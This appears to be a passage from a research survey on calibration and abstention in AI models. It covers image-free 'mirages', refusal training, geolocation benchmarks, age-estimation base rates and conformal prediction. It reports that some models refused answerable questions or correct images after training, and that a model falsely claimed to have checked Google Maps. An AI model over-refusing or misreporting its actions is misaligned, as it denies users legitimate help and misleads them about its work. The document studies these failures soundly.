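A rational guesser should not do this. Learning that the image is missing is a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't change which answer is most likely, and the question's text was the same both times. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the question when it behaves as if it had an image, and reasons more cautiously when it is told that it doesn't. But the request for a reason might also have changed the answers, and the comparison used only one model. It also involved no real images, so it is weak evidence about what a model does when it has one.

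People who write benchmarks often ask a model to guess without the image so that they can discard the questions it gets right. This check probably misses some questions that a model can answer from the text alone.

### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. The training loss is the average logarithmic score of the correct answers, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For a question Q, an image V and an answer A, the lowest possible loss is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer given both the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q). The cost of ignoring it is therefore

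H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Take a yes-or-no question that the image always settles. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of zero. If 90% of the answers are "yes", the best a model can do without looking is to give "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average loss is

−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats

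| Share of "yes" answers | Cost of ignoring the image | Accuracy without the image |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 50% |
| 90% | 0.33 nats | 90% |
| 99% | 0.06 nats | 99% |

When the answers are predictable from the questions, training puts little pressure on a model to use the image. Some pressure remains, however, so a flexible model with enough training would still learn to use it. The theory therefore needs the further claim that the language part of the model already predicts text so well that the vision part receives only a weak training signal. The pressure also varies by subject. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

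### Filling in the likeliest image

The same paper offers an explanation of what a model does when the image is missing. Training always pairs a question with its own image, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

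They then approximate this average by the answer for the single most likely image. Suppose 70% of the mole photographs in the training data showed melanoma. Averaging would match the data and give melanoma a probability of 70%. Using only the most likely photograph would give it nearly 100%, which is overconfident. The approximation is accurate only when almost all the likely images lead to the same answer.

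Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses varied over the 200 runs, which fits averaging over possible scans better than the approximation of using only the likeliest scan. The approximation would have given nearly the same diagnosis each time. Averaging is still enough to produce a mirage, because a written answer drawn from the average names one disease and leaves out the 70%.

Ahmed and colleagues also use this idea to explain the serious diagnoses. People tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so a model learns from images that show more disease than ordinary scans do. This explanation is plausible, but the averaging is an assumption of the theory, and testing the explanation would require access to the models' training data.

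### Training a model to decline

The theory suggests two changes to training, which Ahmed and colleagues combined in a method called TIDE. Its opening stage trains the component that passes image information to the language model. For each question, this stage compares the correct image with incorrect ones, giving each a score s for how well it matches, and minimizes

−ln [exp(s of correct image) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all candidates]

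With five candidates, a component that ignores the images gives them equal scores and has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. A component can get a lower loss only by distinguishing the images.

The next stage trains the language model on four versions of each question. One has the correct image, and the model learns to answer as usual. The other three have a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as a different chest X-ray), or a wrong image from an unrelated domain. For these, the model learns to reply that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question is about.

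Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten publicly downloadable models, repeating the training for some to make 15 versions. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions. When the image was blank or wrong, the models answered as if it supported the question 45% to 88% of the time before training and 3% to 18% afterwards. The table gives the average over four training runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely.

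| Image supplied | Outcome measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, unrelated domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining errors involve an image of the right type that doesn't match the question, such as another patient's X-ray. A blank image is recognizable without reading the question, but the model can reject a mismatched one only by checking whether it shows what the question asks about. People find these cases hard too, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 blank images.

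The last row of the table shows that training also makes the model refuse more correct images. Suppose 10,000 questions arrive and 1% have a blank or wrong image, in the same proportions as in the test. Training would reduce the number of mirages from about 45 to 9 but raise the number of correct images refused from about 257 to 1,465, which is roughly 34 extra refusals for each mirage prevented. More than two thirds of the reduction in mirages comes from blank images, which ordinary software could detect without any extra refusals.

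The share of correct images refused also varied unpredictably. It ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four Qwen runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, had a mirage rate of only 3% but refused 44% of correct images. Adjusting the refusal threshold after training helps somewhat. In one Qwen run, it reduced refusals from 29% to 10%, with a mirage rate of 10%.

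The image-matching stage by itself raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. The paper proves that such a stage prevents a model from ignoring the image, but the proof applies to a slightly different score, and training with that score left the mirage rate near its original level. Further training on correct images alone raised the rate to 96%, so ordinary training can make the problem worse. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77%. The rate fell to 6% only with training on blank and wrong images. These results support the idea that models misbehave on inputs that training never covered, and give less support to the idea that a loss rewarding use of the image fixes the problem.

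The absolute rates are probably too high, both before and after training, because another AI model judged the answers, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts. The five versions they checked still ranked in the same order after correction. On a separate benchmark with differently constructed wrong images, TIDE also lowered the mirage rate from 38% to 5% without reducing accuracy.

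### Looking for mirages inside the model

Tests that remove the image can't show whether a model ignores an image it is given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two open models answering questions with the image present. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal states to separate answers that used the image from answers that didn't.

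Nobody can observe that difference directly, so the researchers inferred it by asking each question with and without the image. They labeled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer both times in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, replied that it couldn't answer or was unsure. On three benchmarks, probes that read one layer at a time matched these labels 57% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the text of the answers matched them 45% to 67% of the time. The internal states therefore seem to contain some information that the text doesn't, but not enough to detect mirage-like answers reliably.

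Another type of probe used the change in the model's internal state when the image was added, and was right 71% to 97% of the time. This result is less impressive because the labels came from comparing the model's answers with and without the image, which anyone who can run the model twice could do without a probe.

The labels are also uncertain. A model that examines a healthy chest X-ray carefully and finds no pneumonia gets the mirage-like label if it would also have guessed "no pneumonia" in similar words without seeing the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Partly because the probes worked best on radiology questions whose wording gives few clues to the answer, they suggest that some mirages come from a false picture formed inside the model and others from the text alone. Testing this would require changing the model's internal states,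 as Golovanevsky and colleagues did for the blue strawberries.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study of text-only reasoning models, describes a similar gap. It reports that the models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to abstain when it isn't.

### Questions with missing facts

Text-only tests remove facts instead of pictures. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one question, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The math and science questions include existing problems with the background deleted and only the final question left.

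In tests of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These two often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

This seems to conflict with LifeEval, where reasoning models were better calibrated than others. But in LifeEval, models give probabilities for questions that all have sensible answers, whereas these questions require a model to detect that something is missing. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with known solutions, so the models may have had little training on problems that have none. The results are too old to show whether current reasoning models have the same weakness.

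A model can sometimes answer a question correctly when the text it is given lacks the necessary facts, because it may know them already. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models passages with each question and called the passages sufficient if they contained enough information for a definite answer. Even with insufficient passages, the leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied the missing information from its training. A model that always abstained when the passages were insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

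When the passages were insufficient, the models still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Supplying passages also made them abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is appropriate, since many passages contained the answer, but Joren and colleagues suspect that any added text makes a model more confident.

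### Confidence as the evidence builds up

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested that suspicion more directly by giving models the same question with different amounts of evidence. They measured whether the evidence was sufficient by how often the model used it to answer correctly in ten attempts. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to answering now instead of seeking more information.

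In one case, a newborn had a bowel disorder that only a biopsy could confirm. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after Li and colleagues trained it to predict its own success rate.

| Evidence supplied | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and physical examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
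| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model was almost certain of its answer regardless of the evidence it had. After training, its confidence rose sharply only when it received the biopsy results, although its 50% confidence based on the history alone was still too high.

A model that stated 50% every time would be calibrated over these four rows, but it would give a doctor no reason to order the biopsy. Li and colleagues show that the squared error of confidence has two parts: the error in each question's average confidence, and the error in how confidence changes between different sets of evidence for that question. Ordinary calibration doesn't limit the second part.

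The same pattern appeared in questions that require three linked facts. Given only the first two facts, a model was 71% confident before training but answered correctly only 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence to 16%. Across four models and three datasets, training reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60%. The researchers chose all the sets of evidence in advance, so the test doesn't show how well a model would decide what to ask for next.

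A simpler remedy is to tell the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small 2026 study of multi-part questions with evidence for only some parts, reports that Setiawan found such an instruction worked well on small models when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. It also reports that Zhang and Wu found models answered too readily when pieces of evidence conflicted.

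### Declining when the evidence is there

Current models can be very good at abstaining when the test offers it as an option. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models decades of satellite data and asked how the land had changed. Every question allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer, and this was correct for 12 questions because the satellites had too few clear views of the site. Each model answered every question three times, so it made 36 attempts at those 12. The table compares results on these questions with results on 73 questions about what was on the ground, all of which could be answered.

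| Model | Correctly abstained, out of 36 | Wrongly abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0% |

With only 12 questions, the difference between 35 and 36 isn't meaningful. The right-hand column distinguishes the best models much better. GPT-6 Astra rarely abstained wrongly on the simulated causal questions described earlier, so how well a model judges when to abstain can differ between tasks.

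Of the 73 questions about what was on the ground, 41 required a model to map the land from images. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 46% to 67% of their attempts at those 41, usually after only two or three steps and mostly without viewing any images. When they did answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. The need for a map doesn't by itself explain the abstentions, because the same models abstained in less than 3% of their attempts at 37 other questions that also required a map but asked for a calculated quantity, such as the trend in a lake's area.

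## Estimates of places and personal traits, and how users rely on them

Outside benchmarks, questions rarely include "insufficient evidence" as an option. Someone who asks a chatbot where an old family photo comes from wants a place name, and a company that treats teenagers differently from adults needs an age group for every account. In both cases the system uses its learned prior to fill in what the partial observation leaves out, and a person or another program acts on the result.

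### Usually close, sometimes on the wrong continent

In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries and asked for the country, city and coordinates of each. The best model, OpenAI's o1, named the right country for 85% of the images and the right city for 14%. Its mean error was 681 km and its median error 183 km. Eight volunteers with little or no practice had a median error of 3,737 km.

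The mean and the median differ so much because a photo can fit two places that are far apart. Suppose a street scene has an 80% chance of being in Portugal and a 20% chance of being in Brazil. A model that always answers "Portugal" might be 100 km off when the country is right and 8,000 km off when it is wrong. Its median error is 100 km, and its mean error is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 8,000 = 1,680 km.

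"Portugal" is still the best single answer, and averaging it with Brazil would give a point in the Atlantic. But a single pair of coordinates leaves out the one-in-five chance that the answer is Brazil. A circle around the best guess also shows the uncertainty poorly, because it would need a radius of about 8,000 km to include both countries. An honest answer would name both countries and give each a probability.

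Later tests show the same pattern with better models. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,152 street images from 123 countries and on 2,929 Google Maps photos of American businesses, parks and other places. The table compares the most accurate model in that study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with o1 in the earlier study.

| Images | Model | Right city | Median error | Mean error |
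|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street View, 88 countries | o1 | 14% | 183 km | 681 km |
| Streets, 123 countries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 4 km | 216 km |
| Places in the United States | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 150 km | 544 km |

Comparing the rows doesn't measure progress, because the images differ. Li and colleagues removed street images that lacked signs or other clear clues, while many of the American photos were taken indoors. But the mean error in the second row is about 50 times the median, compared with less than four times for o1. A user who checks a few of Gemini's answers and finds them all within a few kilometers learns little about how far off the bad ones will be.

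Average distances can also make a model look more accurate than it is if it skips images. Gemini 1.5 Pro named the right country less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (83% against 92%) but had a lower mean error, 161 km. This is probably because the study could measure distance only when a model returned usable coordinates, so failures to return them on hard images would have lowered the average.

How accurately an AI model locates a photo depends at least as much on the kind of photo as on the model. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, compared 25 models on four collections of images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came within 1 km on 61% of the photos in a collection resembling social media posts, where about 85% of the photos contained some text. On street views from around the world, it came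 within 100 km only 12% of the time. Users therefore can't tell from one accuracy figure how well a model will locate their own photos.

### Explanations that don't come from the picture

Models usually give reasons for a location, which might seem to offer a way to check it. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared those reasons with explanations by three top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess the location of street scenes. The players named the right country for 90% to 97% of scenes, Gemini 3 Pro for 90% and GPT-5 for 88%. The models were therefore nearly as accurate as the players, although the players sometimes had a compass that the models lacked.

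The explanations were much worse. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the country as Ukraine, but it read a particular town's name into blurred Cyrillic letters that it reported on a bus stop. It also claimed to have confirmed the location by searching Google Maps, which it could not access.

Talreja and colleagues scored each explanation from 0 to 100 by how well it matched an expert's. The experts scored 57 against one another, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. A language model that received the name of the place but no picture scored 18. Llama-3.2-11B, a small open model that received the picture, scored only 24, even though it named the right country 58% of the time. Some of the details a small model reports may therefore come from what is typical of the country it has already chosen, rather than from the picture. A low score doesn't prove that a particular clue is false,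 because experts can also cite different clues for the same place, which is why they scored only 57.

### Better in some regions than in others

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents EarthWhere, a benchmark that includes 310 images from videos in which people work out a location step by step. For some images the answer is a written address, and a model gets credit for each level it has right, from the country down to the street. Without web search, ten models averaged 61% on images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, and 18% on images from the Chinese site Bilibili, mostly of China. The paper describes the YouTube score as 42.7% higher, but the gap is 42.7 percentage points, and the YouTube score is more than three times the Bilibili score.

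Region may not account for all of this gap, because the people who make videos for the two sites could choose puzzles of different difficulty. The published percentages also imply that only about 26 of the YouTube images had written answers. In the larger set of images with coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better on the YouTube images, coming within 200 km on 86% of them, compared with 53% of the Bilibili ones.

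Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was highest in North America, Western Europe and Australia, and *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee and Trivedi, 2026) reports a severe bias between developed and developing regions. A learned prior could produce this pattern. If a model trained on far more photos of one country than of its neighbor, it would tend to choose the first country whenever a scene could belong to either. That would help users whose photos have the same mix of countries as the training data and hurt everyone else. Confidence that is right on average could be far too high for those other users.

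### Looking again and searching

More evidence should reduce such errors. When Jay and colleagues let models turn the camera and guess again, up to five times, mean error fell by 28% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mukherjee and Trivedi found that models were also more accurate when they could move through the streets. But models that began with a wrong idea were poor at correcting it, like the robot that trusted a bad hint.

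In the EarthWhere tests, web search raised the average score for street-level addresses from 72% to 77% on YouTube images and from 21% to 23% on Bilibili images. But when models only had to choose among four countries, search lowered accuracy slightly on average, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points. Qian and colleagues suggest that those images contained too little detail to search for.

Reverse image search hurt accuracy more in the test by Jay and colleagues, where GPT-4o's mean error rose from 793 to 1,470 km. In the same table, the share of correct countries fell from 80% to 4%, which is hard to reconcile with a median error of only 368 km. Some of that drop may come from how the experimenters recorded the answers.

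### Does confidence track distance?

Li and colleagues asked every model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. For GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, higher ratings generally went with more accurate guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave higher ratings than o3, although the two were about equally accurate on the street images, so the ratings didn't work for comparing models. They can help a user rank one model's guesses, but their calibration can't be checked because a rating such as 4 isn't tied to a probability or distance.

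*TimeSpot* (2026), which tests models on where and when a photo was taken, reports expected calibration error instead.

| Model | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.10 | 0.14 |

All four models were overconfident, and all were worse calibrated about the country than about the continent. These calibration errors are modest compared with those for intervals around statistics. However, the table has no results below the country level, and a user trying to identify a street would need to know how well calibrated the models are at that scale.

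A model with a low average error can still make confident mistakes. *GeoSEAN* (2026) describes a specialized classifier for countries in Southeast Asia. Most of its correct answers had a confidence above 0.9, and its wrong answers were spread over lower values, so low confidence was a useful warning. But some wrong answers had a confidence near or above 0.9, because neighboring countries can have very similar roads, shops and plants.

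### When the user supplies a location

People often tell a chatbot roughly where they were. To study this, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, showed five models street photos from 109 sites in 30 cities. They paired each photo with different hints of the form "I took this photo near X", where X was between 0.5 and 6 km away. Every hint was true but imprecise.

When the photo was too unclear to read, the models repeated the user's hint, so the median error equaled the distance between the hinted place and the true one. When the photo was clear, the error was between 0.24 and 0.69 times that distance, depending on the model, or about 1 to 2.8 km for a hint that was 4 km off. One of the five models was less accurate with a true hint than with none.

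Repeating the hint is a reasonable guess if the photo contains no information, just as 2.2 kg was a reasonable weight for the parcel in the dark photo. In that case, the model should also give a range of several kilometers. Without one, users may take the reply as independent confirmation of what they told the model.

The models repeated distant hints almost as often as near ones, and the rates differed by less than three percentage points. Zhang and Wang note that a place's name doesn't reveal how far away the photographer stood, so the models had no basis for discounting the distant hints. A name can indicate whether people commonly use the place to say where they are, but that made almost no difference either. Warning the models that the user might be mistaken made them follow the hint less, which helped only when the photo was clear.

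Zhang and Wang also asked the models to check a claim, as a delivery company might when a driver sends a photo to prove arrival. The model had to decide whether the photo came from within 150 m of a stated place. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that rejected every claim would score well on a test where most claims were false. Signal detection theory uses this measure instead:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

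where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A model that accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 could mean accepting 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, which would still let through nearly a third of false arrivals. None of the five models reached 1 at the precision such a use requires.

When the models accepted a false claim, they stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84% of cases, so high confidence gave little protection against false claims. The figure doesn't show how often confident acceptances were wrong, because that also depends on how many true claims the models accepted with the same confidence.

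### A person in the picture

A hint can also come from someone's appearance. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to insert a person in the foreground of 329 photos, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. They made 28 versions of each photo, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothing. The place stayed the same, so a model that relied on the scene should have kept its answer.

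Continent-level accuracy fell by 16% to 47%, depending on the model, when the person's apparent race didn't match the region. For some groups, accuracy rose when it did match. The models were evidently using people's appearance as a clue to location. The image editor also altered some of the background, but tests that masked parts of the image indicated that these changes couldn't fully explain the drop.

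A model can reasonably use that clue to decide an unclear case, just as it can use the usual number of legs to interpret a blurred picture, but the clue should barely matter once the model has recognized a landmark. In the experiment, the effect was stronger when the scene gave little evidence, as expected, but accuracy still fell when the photo contained a recognized landmark.

A clue that helps on average still leads to errors concentrated among particular people. A system that follows the statistics will misplace travelers, migrants and members of minorities more often than anyone else, because their appearance doesn't match those statistics.

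### Personal traits and age

Models can also infer facts about a person. Jay and colleagues cite Staab and others, who showed that language models can infer demographic traits from what people write, and Tömekçe and others, who did the same with images from social media.

High accuracy on such a task can be easy to achieve. On a forum where most members are men, always answering "male" is usually right, just as always answering "four legs" was for the animals. A useful test would compare a model's accuracy with that of this simple guess, and report the model's confidence separately for people who fit the usual pattern and people who don't.

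Age estimates have the same problem, and here a wrong guess can change what someone is allowed to do. The following figures are invented. Suppose 10% of a service's users are minors, and a test classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. Among 1,000 users:

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 90 | 10 |
| 900 adults | 90 | 810 |

If 10% of users are minors and the system is nine times as likely to flag a minor as an adult, half of the flagged users are adults. A system that assigned a 90% probability to each flagged user being a minor would be overconfident by 40 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the mix of users. If only 1% were minors, about 92% of the flagged users would be adults, and if 30% were minors, about 21% would be.

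A company might choose to restrict people it thinks are probably adults. If failing to detect a minor is k times as bad as restricting an adult, the best policy is to restrict anyone whose probability of being a minor is above 1/(1 + k). With k = 9, the threshold is 10%. Most users just above that threshold are adults, but restricting them doesn't make the system overconfident, because treating someone as a minor is a decision about risk, not an estimate of age. Anyone assessing such a system needs to see the probability behind each decision.

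An average error rate also hides how hard it is to classify users near the age limit. Suppose a program's estimates of age from a face have errors with a standard deviation of three years. With a cutoff at 18, it would pass 37% of 17-year-olds. Raising the cutoff to 25 would reduce that to 0.4%, but the program would then stop 84% of 22-year-olds. A test on people of all ages would show high overall accuracy with either cutoff, because it would include many 50-year-olds, whom the program almost never mistakes for minors.

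An outsider judging an age test in actual use needs to know the share of minors among its users, the error rates at each age near the limit, and the threshold the company chose. A statement that the test is "90% accurate" leaves out all three.

### How people respond to confident wording

The harm from a wrong estimate depends on whether anyone believes it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in two stages in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They first gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, and used examples to prompt them to include phrases such as "I think" or "It's definitely". Native or advanced speakers then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings labeled the other models' answers.

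About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The averages for two versions of Llama 3.1 were 39% for the larger and 49% for the smaller. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were somewhat more accurate than its others, but Llama's wording gave almost no indication of whether an answer was right.

In the second stage, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences between the languages couldn't be due to comparing different groups of people.

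| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the product of the two rates "overreliance risk" and conclude that it is about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. But the two rates come from different questions. People might rely on a model more for obscure capitals than for the school and professional subjects in the first stage, and the model's error rate could also be quite different on the geography questions than on those subjects.

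The product also covers only strongly worded answers, and how often a model gives one depends on the language. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers, so about 3.1% of all its English answers would be strongly worded, wrong and believed. In Japanese, it hedged 59% of its answers, so at most 41% were strongly worded and at most 4.8% would also be wrong and believed. If the true share of strongly worded answers in Japanese were below 27%, answers that are strongly worded, wrong and believed would be less common than in English.

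However, hedging protected Japanese readers less than one would expect. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers use hedges routinely and don't read them as real doubt. A model that translated its English hedges word for word would therefore convey less doubt in Japanese.

Whether people relied on the models too much is harder to say. If strongly worded answers are right 89% of the time, someone who accepts them 66% of the time may be too cautious, at least when little is at stake. The same acceptance rate looks careless with the smaller Llama model, whose strongly worded English answers were wrong 38% of the time. Participants saw only the opening words of a reply, so they could not tell an accurate model from an inaccurate one. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to wording than that they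 trust any particular model too much.

### What only real use can reveal

Rathi and colleagues had to prompt their models for expressions of certainty because, according to earlier research they cite, models seldom use them unprompted. That research also found that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. Everyday users may therefore most trust answers that contain no statement of confidence, and a calibration score can't assess those answers.

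Real use can also reveal errors that a benchmark's scoring misses. The GeoContext study began when one of its researchers photographed a building while traveling and asked a model what it was. The model named a more famous building a few hundred meters away. That answer would get an excellent score based on distance, but it was useless to someone who wanted to identify the building.

Companies that run chatbots could measure how often this happens, since they have users' questions, including any hints, and the corrections users send afterward. Outside researchers mostly have to invent the questions. They also can't check whether a regional bias comes from the training data because, as Grainge and colleagues point out, the makers of closed models don't disclose that data. They may not see a model's full reasoning either. When Qian and colleagues tried to score how well GPT-5 used the clues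 in a photo, they received only short summaries of its reasoning, so its low score may be weak evidence of how it reached its answers.

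## Methods for correcting overconfident estimates

A user who sees only a model's final answers can correct its intervals if she knows how far off they were on similar questions. Other methods change how she queries the model or how developers train it, and most of these require more access to the model. Some methods improve the estimate itself, while others only make its stated uncertainty more accurate.

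### Widening intervals by past errors

Conformal prediction resizes intervals using past errors so that they reach a chosen coverage. A common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps when the estimates are intervals:

1. Set aside n questions with known answers that nobody used to build or tune the estimator.
2. Get an interval from L to U for each question.
3. Give each interval an error score, the larger of L − y and y − U, where y is the true value. The score is positive if the interval missed and negative if it contained the truth.
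4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position k, which is the desired coverage times n + 1, rounded up.
5. Move both ends of every new interval outward by that score.

Suppose a user has 19 past questions about percentages and wants 90% coverage. Then k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the three largest scores are 7, 9 and 25 percentage points, the 18th smallest is 9. A new interval from 15% to 20% becomes 6% to 29%.

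The method works because the new question also has an error score, although it is still unknown. If the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than the 18th smallest old score, so the widened interval has an 18/20, or 90%, probability of containing the truth. This holds regardless of how the model produced its intervals or how bad they were.

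A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 questions, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n, and only an infinitely wide interval satisfies the guarantee.

### Results on language models' intervals

Epstein and colleagues applied this method to FermiEval, where the models' 99% ranges had contained only 65% of the answers. Coverage rose almost exactly to the requested level for all three commercial models. The Winkler score, where lower is better, fell by 25% on average at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level.

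Even so, the corrected ranges were probably too wide to be much use at 99%. When coverage equals the level requested, the Winkler score reduces to

average score = average width + 2 × average distance of the missed answers

GPT-4o-mini's corrected 99% ranges scored 109, measured in powers of ten. If the missed answers lay an average of 20 powers of ten outside their ranges, the ranges spanned about 69 powers of ten. The procedure adds the same amount to every range, and FermiEval includes a few enormous answers. With 500 calibration questions, the fifth-largest error would set the 99% adjustment for every range.

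Hobor and colleagues instead scaled the adjustment to each interval by dividing each error by the width of the stated interval, so wider intervals grew by more. Coverage was between 9% and 44% before the correction, which brought it close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

The intervals typically had to become 4 to 10 times as wide. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5, and the paper's formula extends the interval on each side of the estimate by the multiplier times the old width. The paper describes the new intervals as only two to five times as wide. With a multiplier of 2, an estimate of 18% with an interval from 13% to 23% would get a new interval from below zero to 38%. With a multiplier of 5, the upper bound would be 68%. Widening the interval would leave the estimate at 18%, even if the true value were 40%.

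These adjustments also rested on very little data. Each group had at most 30 calibration questions. With so few, the rule picks the largest score at the 95% level, so the model's single worst answer set the width for the whole group. Hobor and colleagues treat 15 questions as enough, but a 95% guarantee requires at least 19.

A method can reach any coverage level by making its intervals wide enough. Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2024) use conformal prediction with scientific simulators in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*. They point out that giving every possible value the same error score produces a region containing all of them, which always covers the true value but gives no information about where it lies. They therefore compare estimators by the size of their corrected regions.

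### When past errors stop being a guide

The ranking argument holds only if the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A random split of one benchmark satisfies this condition by design, and both studies tested their corrections this way.

A user's next question may not resemble the questions used to measure a model's past errors. Suppose the model's errors on familiar topics are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a user sets 90% intervals from them. On a topic where the standard deviation is 2 points, the same intervals would contain the truth only 59% of the time. Old errors also stop being a reliable basis for intervals when a company updates its model, because they came from a different system.

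The guarantee also averages over the sets of past questions that the user might have collected. About one in twelve sets of 19 questions will give a "90%" adjustment whose true coverage is below 80%. With 999 questions, the true coverage will usually be within two points of 90%.

### Why no method can guarantee every case

Even with many exchangeable questions, the guarantee holds only on average across cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Her 95% intervals could contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25, as long as coverage is higher among older patients.

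A patient would prefer an interval with a 95% chance of being right for someone exactly like her. Earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions about the data, such intervals must be infinitely wide on average. This is because when the records contain finely measured quantities, such as weight, no past patient matches the new one exactly. Unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the past data don't limit what could happen to her.

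As a compromise, Barber and colleagues sought 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage across all patients. If such intervals missed for more than 5% of a group that large, those misses alone would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. But 99.5% intervals are much wider than 95% intervals and need at least 199 past cases. They prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better.

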